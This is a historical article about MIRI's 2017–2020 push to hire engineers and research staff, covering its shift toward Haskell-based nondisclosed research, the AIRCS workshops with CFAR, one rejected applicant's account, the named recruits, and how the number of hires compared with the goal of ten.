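# MIRI's 2018–2019 hiring push for engineers and research staff

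## Why MIRI began to recruit programmers, 2017–2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Until 2017 its research was mostly mathematics. In December 2017 it announced that it wanted to hire around ten research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. The expansion that followed lasted until 2020. MIRI has published little of the research it hired these people to do, so outsiders can learn much more about the recruiting than about the research.

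MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its first mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. By MIRI's own later account, he decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in threats to humanity's survival, and from 2013 it concentrated on a mathematical programme called Agent Foundations.

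Agent Foundations, whose agenda MIRI published in 2014, is about how to describe reasoning and decision-making in idealised agents. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, whereas the usual mathematical models separate the agent from its environment, as a chess player is separate from the board. The system would also be smaller than that world and have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others. One result of the programme, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

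The 2018 Update (MIRI 2018) was posted on 22 November 2018 under the name of MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares. It called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which meant making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense, and did not offer the work as a design for a safe AI. Soares gave the example of infinity. Neither a ten-year-old nor the best mathematicians of 1700 could make sense of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought that words like "optimization" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700, and that nobody could safely aim a powerful AI at a task until someone had clarified them.

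Few people could do this work. MIRI wrote that it had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and that it had needed an extremely close match in research taste. These people also had to work largely independently, since the problems came without instructions. MIRI usually hired people it already knew from visits, summer programmes and online discussion, so the team could grow only as fast as its circle of acquaintances.

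### From machine learning to Haskell

MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its senior staff now put more weight on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving soon, partly because of the money and excitement that AI research was attracting. In 2016, MIRI had added a second agenda alongside Agent Foundations, on alignment for advanced machine-learning systems. The first call for engineers matched this new agenda. *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (April 2017) offered paid internships of two to three months. Interns would replicate recent machine-learning papers, try variations, and later build quick prototypes of alignment ideas. MIRI meant to try out many more people than it would keep, and it asked for candidates willing to take "a below-market rate".

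That was a fairly conventional job, but MIRI went on to recruit for stranger research. This research grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had begun a forerunner of it around 2015. MIRI said its staff built software systems to test their intuitions, then built the infrastructure to repeat such tests quickly. The goal was still deconfusion. Soares warned that anyone who found logical induction dull would probably find the new work dull too.

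MIRI began to recruit programmers because it now believed it could turn the hours of excellent engineers, from a variety of backgrounds, into research progress. Soares wrote that the new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than Agent Foundations did, so a newcomer needed less of the founders' taste to see what to do next. MIRI therefore still looked for taste but could demand somewhat less of it. It also had more money than before and was in a hurry.

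Outsiders had little evidence for checking the claim about scale. MIRI published three themes but no technical detail. Soares called the research "blue sky" and guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in it. He wrote that its algorithms would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon", and that the case that it reduced anyone's confusion so far rested mostly on abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations.

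The first theme was a new low-level foundation for optimisation. Most modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting network often works well, but nobody designed its inner parts, and people struggle to understand them. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be transparent from the start and as widely applicable as gradient descent, though it did not expect the alternative to be as fast or efficient as machine learning.

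The second theme was which parts of cognition one could build so that an observer can recognize them as cognition. MIRI wanted to do this without returning to "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of hand-written symbols and rules, and without neglecting processing below the level of symbols. The third theme was experimental work that put certain alignment problems into computational environments. MIRI thought these problems were deeper than any that researchers had handled that way before.

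The staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language for functional programming, which builds software out of mathematical functions. They often thought about the code through type theory, the formal study of the kinds of data a program handles. A textbook example, not taken from MIRI's unpublished code, shows the appeal. In Haskell, a function of type `[a] -> [a]` takes a list of items of any kind and returns a list of items of the same kind. The programmer who writes it cannot know whether the items will be numbers, names or chess positions, so the function has no way to make new ones. Leaving aside functions that crash or never finish, it can only reorder, drop or repeat items from the input. A reader can tell this from the type alone, and it holds for every function of that type. If a programmer gives this type to a function that adds the number 7 to each list, the compiler rejects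 it before the program runs.

Dependent types go further by letting a type mention a value. For example, a function's type can specify that joining lists of length *n* and *m* yields a list of length *n + m*, and the computer checks that the code does this.

Such guarantees appeal to people who want to know what a system can and cannot do, and who do not trust a few successful trial runs. MIRI said that all its new approaches used high-level abstractions "to enable coherent reasoning about the systems we build", and it promised recruits clear feedback, such as code that type-checks or a proof that goes through. But a type checker confirms only what the programmer has managed to express as a type. Nobody knew how to express "aligned" that way, and finding the right concepts still required the theorists.

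Type theory was also part of MIRI's more mathematical work. In an undated advertisement, MIRI looked for a research fellow to write a strongly typed language within itself, as a first step towards understanding systems that prove theorems about similar systems. It wanted experience in functional programming, preferably with dependent types.

### The goal of December 2017

MIRI (2017) announced in its fundraising post of 1 December 2017 that it aimed to hire "around ten new research staff over the next two years ...". MIRI's term "research staff" includes researchers and engineers but not operations staff. The goal replaced a more cautious plan to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and then stop. MIRI now expected to reach that size much sooner and to exceed it.

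MIRI expected the amount of extra money it could use to rise roughly in line with the number of researchers and engineers it added, and it did not expect to run out of important work for them. It also thought engineers were easier to find than pure researchers, because someone who implements an experiment does not have to invent a research programme alone. Even so, it called finding them "by no means an easy hiring problem".

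That caution had some basis. More research staff than usual had left in 2017, and the team had grown less than MIRI had budgeted for. In an organisation this small, a few departures each year can offset most of the hiring.

MIRI had already made its first round of engineering hires, and named two of them, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Liptrap had spent four years at Google working on the Knowledge Graph, the company's database of facts about people, places and things, and had been a bioinformatician at the University of California, Berkeley. He also had a doctorate in mathematics, on the category theory behind topological quantum computing. Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, a search startup, and had attended the first of MIRI's summer fellows programmes, where he studied the consequences of proposed goal systems for AI. Both were working programmers, but Liptrap had trained as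 a mathematician and Tarleton already had ties to MIRI, so hiring them did not yet show that MIRI could recruit from a wider pool.

The post still asked for engineers, "particularly ones with machine learning experience". MIRI had changed its mind about pay since April and was now generally happy to give excellent applicants for the research team whatever salary they needed to join. That month, it also updated the April advertisement to say that it now cared less about interns and more about skilled engineers who could start full-time.

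### The appeal of 2018

By the 2018 Update, MIRI had stopped asking for machine-learning experience. It asked for people who "natively think in math or code", took the problem of becoming less confused about alignment seriously, and were generally capable. The standard was "high-end Google programmer levels of capability". Applicants did not need "a halo of destiny", a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

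Soares offered recruits work that he and several colleagues believed had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival. He also promised problems close to basic questions about intelligence and agency, colleagues who came in every day meaning to make headway, and freedom from writing grant proposals. He said that salaries were more flexible than people supposed, that MIRI valued weekends and holidays, and that it would help with the move. Anyone who wanted to join the most exciting projects had to be in Berkeley. Soares added that MIRI would be "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job", and he recommended that readers who cared about the problem also consider the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

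In its fundraising post a few days later, MIRI (2018) said its donors' unexpected generosity in 2017 had made it more willing to offer competitive salaries to top technical people. It had also raised the pay of some existing staff who had earlier asked for little. About nineteen months before, it had been asking engineers to accept less than the market rate. MIRI was still hiring for Agent Foundations, but much more slowly and, as before, by getting to know people first.

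MIRI sought out Haskell programmers, although the 2018 Update did not make Haskell a requirement. On 28 November 2018 it announced that Edward Kmett, a prolific author of Haskell libraries, had joined to pursue his own research and help with recruiting. MIRI said the announcement should "double as a hiring pitch". It argued that the building blocks of current AI were not transparent enough, that someone would have to develop new foundations, and that functional programmers, who combine theoretical rigour with hands-on engineering, tended to have the right skills. It believed that its new research could absorb many of them. A year later, MIRI (2019) wrote more specifically that a significant portion of its current work was in Haskell and benefited from experience with dependent types, and it invited any programmer "who loves hunting for the most appropriate abstractions" to apply.

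The other obvious source of recruits was effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many of them were programmers, some of whom took well-paid jobs to give the money away. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who helped with recruiting, urged programmers in the movement to apply or write to him. In November 2018 he said that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but that about ten over the next year was more likely.

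Yet MIRI, OpenAI and others were struggling to fill jobs of this kind. In *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (2019), Jeff Kaufman described an email survey of 40 people, mostly engineers, in which 30 per cent wanted to move to more valuable work and another 40 per cent were potentially interested. The survey was small and Kaufman could only guess at why the jobs stayed empty, but several of the guesses fit MIRI well. One was location, as Kaufman lived in Boston and wanted neither to leave nor to work remotely. Another was pay, because people might assume they would have to take a large cut and never ask. Kaufman doubted that a lack of ability explained everything, having met a number of Google engineers who were looking for more directly valuable work, and Google was the standard MIRI had named. A further guess was that MIRI's own wording put good people off, since a job notice for "engineers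 with extremely strong programming skills" might lead some of them to rule themselves out. If so, the line about the halo of destiny was a sensible correction, though only people who read far into a very long post would have seen it.

### Recruiting for research that MIRI would not describe

In the same post that asked engineers to join, MIRI explained why it would not tell them in any detail what they would be working on. Its research was now "nondisclosed by default", so most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them. The first drawback MIRI listed was that it would be harder to attract and evaluate researchers, because sharing less work meant fewer chances to test whether a collaboration suited both sides.

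MIRI accepted this drawback for several reasons. Ideas that make alignment clearer might also help someone build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which ones would. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a calculation but never speeds the calculation up, so its discoverer could publish it without worry. Probability theory looks just as harmless, but it was central to how people arrived at machine learning. MIRI did not know which of the two its own results would resemble.

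The second reason bears more directly on the staff MIRI was hiring. Soares wrote that researchers who worried about where an idea might lead flinched from having it at all. When MIRI set up closed retreats and closed rooms, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This is testimony from insiders, including Soares, rather than a measurement, but it explains why MIRI expected secrecy to speed up research on balance, even if it slowed hiring. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI doubted that half-formed ideas would help them much. The policy was feasible by then, as it had not been some years earlier, because money was less scarce and MIRI no longer saw outreach as its particular strength.

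MIRI and the programmers it hoped to hire had little way to assess each other in advance. Someone drawn to Agent Foundations could read the papers, work through published exercises and post ideas on a public forum where MIRI's researchers would see them, and after a few months each side would know something about the other. None of this was possible with the new research. Candidates knew only its three themes and a programming language, and had Soares's word that the work was going well, yet they had to consider leaving a good job and perhaps moving to California. MIRI could not watch candidates work on the real problems before letting them in. It said it would work hard to offset this drawback in particular, and nearly all the first steps it proposed involved meeting someone: a talk with Shlegeris or another member of staff, an internship, or a four-and-a-half-day workshop for programmers,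 which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nearby nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques.

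## How candidates were found and tested, 2018–2020

MIRI and CFAR's workshop for programmers, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), became the centre of MIRI's recruiting. Other candidates came through a summer fellows programme, paid internships, retraining grants or job applications. These routes overlapped. Some workshop participants became interns, the summer 2018 interns attended the fellows programme, and MIRI could ask job applicants to attend a workshop before it decided whether to hire them.

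Shlegeris did much of this work. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session, he wrote that he split his time about equally between technical work and recruiting or outreach. He handled intake for AIRCS and taught there, did most of the technical interviews for engineers, and managed the retraining grants. To find candidates, he also took a group of effective altruists on a five-day trip along the East Coast to visit local groups and meetups for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex.

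### The AIRCS workshops

The workshop series began in February 2018. That September, MIRI described the workshops as invite-only and aimed at potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds, though anyone interested could email Shlegeris. Later there was an open application form. MIRI's web page for the series, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, described four days at CFAR's house, a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley. MIRI and CFAR charged nothing and covered travel from anywhere in the world. They drew participants largely from communities whose style of thinking they thought suited the problem, such as functional programmers.

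Participants did not have to be computer scientists or know anything about AI risk beforehand. CFAR (2019) wrote in its year-end progress report that most were programmers but that it also accepted mathematicians, physicists and others with significant technical skill. About half the curriculum was CFAR's usual material on reasoning, such as double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the claim their disagreement depends on. The other half was about alignment, including ideas from researchers outside MIRI such as Paul Christiano.

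Kmett, the Haskell programmer, attended roughly eight to ten of these workshops. He later said he had a reputation among functional programmers and did not want to give them a wrong impression of MIRI, so he used the workshops to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked on people like them.

MIRI still could not show candidates its research, but over four days in a house it could watch them think and argue about related questions. CFAR said one benefit of the workshops was that MIRI got to know candidates better, and CFAR hoped this would improve the average quality of hires.

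MIRI ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018. By the time it reviewed the year, one participant had joined full-time, four had taken internships, and around ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several more had gone to other safety organisations.

MIRI did not publish attendance figures, but Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, said the workshops usually had about 15 participants. She was commenting on *AIRCS Workshop* (2020), Arthur Milchior's account of the process as an unsuccessful applicant. Eight workshops of that size would have had about 120 places in total, so the one hire represents less than 1 per cent of places and the four interns about 3 per cent.

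The rate looks better over a longer period. By December 2019, MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates, by CFAR's count. Salamon's figure of about nine workshops a year implies roughly 17 workshops and 255 places by then, which gives an estimate of one hire for every three workshops, or every 40 or so places. Some people attended more than once, so the rate per person would be higher. If other workshops were as large as Milchior's, which he remembered as having about 20 participants, the rate would be lower.

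A hire could easily come a year or more after the workshop. Shlegeris said that MIRI often wanted to know people fairly well before offering them a job, and that he had come to think it was worth taking longer and starting with an internship or a trial. Some people attended several workshops over months or years while they learned about the field. CFAR had seen effects take a couple of years to appear in earlier programmes of this kind. The figures for 2018 alone are therefore too low. Even so, MIRI had hoped that about ten of that year's participants might join within a year. The six hires at the end of 2019 included the one it had already counted, so at most five of the hoped-for ten had joined. The number is lower still if any of those five first attended a workshop in 2019.

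### Summer fellows, interns and retraining grants

The summer fellows programme was longer and more mathematical, and took place once a year. MIRI and CFAR ran it together, mainly for people who might want to work on Agent Foundations problems. In 2018 it lasted two and a half weeks and, according to MIRI, drew over 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. The share of applicants who could get in fell from 40 per cent to under 18 per cent.

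MIRI thought the 2018 programme had gone deeper into alignment problems than earlier ones and started more lasting collaborations. The fellows published a burst of blog posts at the end, including one on dependent type theory. The 2019 programme ran for 14 days and was attended by 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019). They tried doing research, practised blogging as a way to develop it, and heard Christiano and another alignment researcher, Andrew Critch, describe their agendas. In its review of 2018, MIRI attributed one hire to AIRCS, the programme meant for engineers, but none to this programme, so its value to the hiring push is hard to judge.

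Internships let MIRI assess candidates for much longer. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018, for an average of about two and a half months. Six came for a ten-week summer programme, which included a workshop with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Much of the six interns' work was on "tiling agents", the problem of how a system could trust a successor that reasons much as it does. The other three came later in the year. MIRI offered interns higher wages than before because those with an engineering bent had other good offers.

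MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine interns and had made formal offers to two when it wrote its review. It hoped at least one would join by the end of 2019. This was a far higher rate of offers than AIRCS achieved, but MIRI had already selected the interns, some possibly at AIRCS. The internships also produced some public research. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI intern, wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and three outside collaborators. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about what can go wrong when a trained system is itself an optimiser with its own objective. Shlegeris later called its ideas "extremely important".

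The AI Safety Retraining Program offered stipends and guidance so that promising programmers and other technical people could leave work and spend three to six months preparing for a career in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave MIRI $150,000 for the program in 2018. Shlegeris chose the recipients. There was no formal application, but people could write to him. MIRI made two grants that year, totalling $54,000. One went to Carroll Wainwright, who then became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other organisations together on AI policy and practice.

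MIRI's retraining grants look more like a service to the rest of the field than a way to fill its own posts. By November 2019 Shlegeris was describing the programme as three months of studying machine learning, a subject MIRI no longer required its engineers to know. He recommended the programme to software engineers who wanted to become research engineers on OpenAI's safety team, and told people who wanted to work at MIRI to learn Haskell and some dependent type theory.

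### One application from start to finish

Anyone could also apply, and MIRI hired some people who knew no Haskell. Still, Shlegeris thought it might be worth taking a Haskell job elsewhere and gambling that MIRI would want you once you were very good at Haskell. He felt slightly awkward recommending a career plan aimed at a single employer.

Milchior was a French logician and former postdoctoral researcher who sometimes programmed. In February 2019 he saw a post in which Shlegeris wrote that every software engineer in effective altruism should apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior did not consider himself part of the movement, and he had read some of MIRI's work but could not picture how anyone would implement it. He applied anyway and wrote an account of each step.

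Milchior began with an online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that tests programmers for employers and whose first employee had been Shlegeris. He found the quiz extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, about his background and motives, he said he was not convinced MIRI's work was important. He argued that because MIRI raised money by persuading people that its work was important, it had a strong incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. He assumed this would end his application, but it didn't.

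The second call was technical, with questions on programming and theory and a short exercise. Milchior solved the exercise but got some of the questions wrong. When asked to design a data structure, he gave a correct answer and knew its worst-case running time but could not prove it, though he realised afterwards that the proof was easy.

Before deciding, MIRI also wanted him to complete a 14-hour programming task over two days and attend AIRCS. It paid him for the task. He kept the rate private, but wrote that two hours' pay was more than a French doctoral student earned in a day. He had never heard of an employer paying for a job test. Shlegeris, the recruiter in his account, replied that the rate was below what a contractor in the San Francisco Bay Area would get, and that the work was unusually difficult.

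Milchior wondered why MIRI had invited him to California before it knew whether he would pass the test. Shlegeris answered that he had thought Milchior was very likely to do well, which he did. So by the time of the workshop, MIRI had largely settled whether he could program and was trying to find out something else.

About a month later Milchior spent five nights at AIRCS. The organisers split participants into small groups for sessions of a little over an hour, and mixed the groups often so that everyone met. In one session Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains, and of all the brains in evolutionary history, with that of present and future computers, and asked what was wrong with the resulting forecast. Milchior thought a great deal was wrong with it, but raised only one objection, that a simulation would need the brains' environments too. He did not mention his larger objection,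 that science does not work by multiplying such numbers. He doubted he could explain it, and added that it "probably would not have helped my recruitment either".

Milchior's main complaint was about the more personal exercises. AIRCS included several sessions of "circling", in which people sit in a group and try to notice and describe what they are feeling. As Milchior understood it, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who were deciding whether to give him an internship. When the instructors taught CFAR's techniques, they asked participants to practise on a real personal problem. One of his biggest problems was that he needed a salary, and the person helping him with it might have a say in whether he was hired. On the last day, the organisers asked him to fill in a feedback form about the workshop while he was still waiting for the result of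 his application.

He raised this with MIRI staff while he was there. One told him to treat the event as a place to socialise and perhaps network, not as an interview. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI did not want to go forward with him "right now".

Shlegeris confirmed in the comments that the workshop had decided the matter. He called Milchior a really smart, good programmer, but had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away. Milchior was invited in case that guess was wrong, and at the workshop Shlegeris concluded that it was right. Shlegeris thought that "as honest as possible" described circling badly, and that he did warn applicants the arrangement would be awkward. He accepted that it was awkward, and wrote that he wished he knew how to do it better. His main strategy was to be open with applicants, which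 he admitted was often not enough.

Milchior answered that he did not remember a warning, though he might have forgotten one, and that he would have liked to hear about the guess beforehand. He seems right on that last point, because MIRI was hard for outsiders to understand, and he could reasonably have supposed that it wanted good programmers and would teach them the rest. Salamon thanked him for describing what had distressed him and said that the organisers kept making small adjustments in response to feedback. She thought job applications were perhaps always a bit awkward.

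Milchior wrote this account from memory, after an intense few days and a rejection, and several people at the workshop corrected details of it. Another commenter thought the mixture of social life and hiring had troubled Milchior more than it troubled most people at such events, but also considered it a widespread problem. Milchior said he was glad to have gone and mainly wanted to prepare future applicants. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his post and the discussion below it, so MIRI was not hiding the criticism.

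How little Milchior learned about the job matters more for the hiring push than the dispute about circling, which is partly a matter of tone. He came to the workshop hoping to learn why MIRI wanted developers and what he would do there. MIRI learned a good deal about him, but he left without those answers, and by the end he felt it would be in bad taste to ask.

### How far AIRCS served MIRI

Salamon also disputed that AIRCS was simply a MIRI recruiting event. She wrote that some people went straight from it to MIRI, while others came back several times, joined a different organisation or realised that AI safety was not for them, and that the organisers intended all of these outcomes. Nearly a year before Milchior's post, CFAR's *January Newsletter* (2019) had listed three purposes for the workshops: helping MIRI recruit, building a wider community of computer scientists who understood alignment,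 and improving CFAR's own teaching.

CFAR wrote in its December 2019 report that the AIRCS workshops were "designed primarily to benefit MIRI's research programs". MIRI paid their direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them, and CFAR gave them about a third of its staff time. CFAR had spent roughly the same total number of days on workshops for three years, so AIRCS took time that would otherwise have gone to other programmes. Together, AIRCS and the summer fellows programme brought the share of CFAR's workshop output devoted to recruiting and training technical safety researchers to about half.

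The work was hard on CFAR's staff, who typically spent about a third of their working days at workshops of various kinds. Five of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by then said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. CFAR did not blame AIRCS in particular.

CFAR counted 12 AIRCS graduates who had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, and believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these cases. Three of the 12 had since left those positions, two of which were internships. If MIRI's six hires were all among the 12, as seems likely, at least half of the group went to MIRI. Others joined OpenAI's alignment team, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Ought, a small research nonprofit.

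CFAR itself made the judgement about nine of the 12, and it used a lenient standard. A few months earlier it had reported eight alumni in new full-time safety jobs, roughly half of whom said that AIRCS had played a substantial role in the move. The earlier figure is probably the better guide to how often the workshops changed someone's career, because it relies on the alumni's own accounts and requires a larger effect. CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise.

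In an online discussion in October 2021, one commenter guessed that CFAR had become about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, apart from an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. A former staff member described a more gradual change. He said that from 2015 to 2018 CFAR mostly did not channel people to MIRI, though it ran some programmes for that purpose and looked out for promising people at its other events. By his account, AIRCS then began as a fairly independent project that used CFAR's logistics, and grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

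The 60 per cent figure was a guess, and it is a little higher than CFAR's own numbers would justify, since some of the half that went to technical safety served other employers. But nobody in the exchange who knew CFAR from the inside denied that it had been a channel to MIRI in these years. CFAR had already told its donors in 2019 that its effects had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought MIRI's research had little value should think less of CFAR's impact too.

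The closest thing to an outside check was a survey by Open Philanthropy, which in late 2020 asked 217 people what had helped them towards work on improving the long-term future. CFAR came in the second tier of influences, partly because of its support for AIRCS and the summer fellows programme. When respondents named either programme, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Salamon had recommended. Organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community, to which CFAR and MIRI both belonged, tended to draw more negative reactions than others, even where their overall effect was strong.

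The survey provides limited evidence about AIRCS. Its public results do not score the workshops separately. Open Philanthropy was also one of MIRI's funders, and it invited mostly people whose careers it already thought promising. Eli Rose, who wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, warned that it was mainly about success stories and that most of the effects it recorded probably dated from 2015 to 2018. AIRCS started only in 2018, and people who left it unpersuaded, as Milchior did, were unlikely to be surveyed.

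## Who joined, and how the number compared with the goal

MIRI's best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, whose arrival it announced on 28 November 2018, six days after the 2018 Update. Kmett maintained a large share of the libraries around Haskell's core, with uses ranging from computer graphics to automatic differentiation, a technique that deep learning uses heavily. Programmers knew him best for popularising lenses, a way of reading and changing one part of a large data structure.

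Lenses make it easier to update nested records in Haskell, where a program never alters an existing value. Suppose a company's record contains a manager, who has an address that includes a city. To change the city, the program must build a new address, then a new manager with that address, then a new company with that manager. A lens can read one field or copy the record with a new value in that field. Lenses can also be combined, so a programmer can write `set (manager . address . city) "Berkeley" company` and the library does the rebuilding. A proper lens obeys certain laws. For example, reading a field right after setting it must return the value just set. Kmett cared about these laws, and in an interview for *Functional Futures*, a podcast by the software company Serokell, he complained that someone else's library used lenses but "mangled the laws".

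Kmett was working on a programming language for Digital Asset, whose clients included stock exchanges, when Soares approached him. He told the story in the Modern CTO Podcast's *Edward Kmett, Head of Software Engineering at Groq*. Soares asked what it would take for him to stop working for finance companies and build what he thought the world needed. Kmett named a figure, more or less to make Soares go away, and six months later Soares agreed to it. The initial money came from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and long-time MIRI donor. Kmett stayed for about four years and described the job as a "blank check to do research" and probably the most rewarding experience of his career.

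His arrival was supposed to draw functional programmers to the new research, but he mainly did other work. He divided his time between recruiting for MIRI and a project he had already been developing on his own, a language and tools for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI said it was a big fan of the project, but that the project was independent of the directions in the 2018 Update and not part of MIRI's core research.

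### What Kmett worked on

Some of Kmett's work is public, unlike most of MIRI's work in these years. One of his projects was a programming language called coda. Its public repository dates to August 2017, more than a year before he joined, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Kmett (2018) uploaded *coda*, an early version of the compiler, to Haskell's package archive two weeks before MIRI announced that he had joined, when the language was still unfinished.

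Kmett told Serokell that coda was an attempt to get the guarantees of dependent types without the usual work. He felt that programmers using Agda and Coq, two languages that let them prove a program correct, had to get the types right at every step and keep too much in mind at once. He wanted to write a program quickly, in large steps, as in Haskell, and then refine it until he could trust it as much as one written in Agda or Coq.

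He also worked on logic programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer searches for one. The resource list *Logic programming* includes slides from his 2019 talk "Logic Programming à la Carte". He wrote some of this code live on the streaming site Twitch. In one undated session, *Haskell Live-Coding, Session 19, Relational Programming, Part 4*, he reworked a small solver for problems that, like sudoku, have a limited set of possible values.

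In an early 2020 comment on Milchior's post about AIRCS, Kmett explained why he worked this way. He said he worked "around the edges", looking for obstacles near MIRI's research that he could remove. Some of his projects needed more outside feedback than he could get working privately. He sometimes helped with the closed research when a project came close to something he knew about, or offered a library, an introduction or a different way to frame the problem. Soares gave him a lot of latitude.

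Kmett moved to Berkeley in 2019 to be closer to the team. At the end of that year, MIRI wrote that he had given its engineering projects "some amount of practical grounding" and had been a huge help with recruiting. Soares thought Kmett's own goal was very ambitious, but said he would feel better about a world with programming languages that were both efficient and open to strong formal guarantees. Outsiders can look at coda and the talks, but they have only these brief remarks about what he contributed to the research MIRI was hiring for.

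### The other recruits

MIRI had announced the hiring of Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun in September 2018, two months before Kmett's. Shlegeris had studied computer science at the Australian National University, worked as a software engineer at PayPal and given talks on the automatic design of data structures. Besides recruiting, he worked mostly on MIRI's unpublished research, which he described as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs. Weinstein-Raun had spent two years at Cruise Automation, a self-driving car company, on the software that plans the car's movements and predicts those of others. Before that he had worked on an automated genomics laboratory. He had come through one of the new AIRCS workshops, so he is the one full-time hire that MIRI credited to them in its review of 2018.

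James Payor joined towards the end of 2018. MIRI (2018) introduced him in a newsletter as a former MIT student of mathematics and computer science who had spent three years at Draftable, a software startup. He also had a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

A year later, in its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI named four more people, including Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and at OpenAI, where he contributed to a bot that played the video game Dota 2. Rafe Kennedy had a degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and had worked at a data science startup. He came to MIRI from the Effective Altruism Hotel, where he had done independent research on existential risk. Seraphina Nix was about to graduate in mathematics from Oberlin College and would start in February 2020. She had done research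 on dark matter and on teaching neural networks school mathematics. MIRI did not say whether Kennedy and Nix would work as engineers or researchers.

The fourth was Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern and co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He had written a functional programming language called Coconut and done software engineering at Google, Yelp and Ripple, but he joined as a researcher in November 2019, after an internship at OpenAI. His arrival appears to have fulfilled MIRI's hope that at least one of its 2018 interns would join by the end of 2019.

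Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he would continue his own agenda of trying to solve "inner alignment for amplification". Amplification is Paul Christiano's idea of having a person answer hard questions with help from AI assistants, then training a new AI to match the combined answers, and repeating the process. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues the objective its trainers used, rather than a different one that also scored well in training. Hubinger said he chose MIRI because it was the most convenient place to continue this work, and that the move reflected no substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety.

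He also kept his research public by default, which he and MIRI agreed was a reasonable exception to the nondisclosure policy because he wanted to collaborate with other safety researchers and with the machine-learning field. Soares commented that if everyone on a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without "a bunch of bureaucracy". The policy existed to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing. This was a gentler policy than readers of the 2018 Update might have expected, and it probably made MIRI easier to join for someone who already had a public research programme.

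Of the eight people MIRI named, Kmett and Hubinger are the only two known to have worked mainly outside the research begun in 2017, and the only two whose introductions mentioned functional programming. The introductions were short and may have left things out, but the other six came mostly from ordinary software jobs, although MIRI had appealed to Haskell programmers.

### The forecasts and the count

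MIRI reported its progress towards the hiring goal several times.

| Date | Research staff added | What MIRI expected |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 0 | Around ten within two years |
| November 2018 | 2 | Ten still "doable (though ambitious)" |
| May 2019 | 3 | Most likely 6–8 by the end of 2019, with 9–10 "quite possible" |
| December 2019 | 8 | A ninth in February 2020, for a team of 20 |

By November 2018, half the time had passed and MIRI had hired two of the ten people it wanted. It kept the goal because it had promising candidates in the pipeline (MIRI 2018), but by May 2019 it had lowered its forecast. MIRI added three people in about the first seventeen months and five in about the next seven. The total of eight was at the top of the lower forecast's most likely range, but two short of the original goal. One more person was due to join two months after the deadline.

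According to a footnote to the December 2019 post, the team of 20 included someone on a six-month trial. That person was probably one of the eight, which would mean MIRI had made seven firm hires by its deadline.

MIRI announced Shlegeris as a new hire in 2018, but its review of that year listed only Weinstein-Raun, Payor and Kmett as new research staff. MIRI probably left him out because he was already on staff when the count began, since he had been recruiting for MIRI since late 2017. If MIRI had counted him, the total would have been nine.

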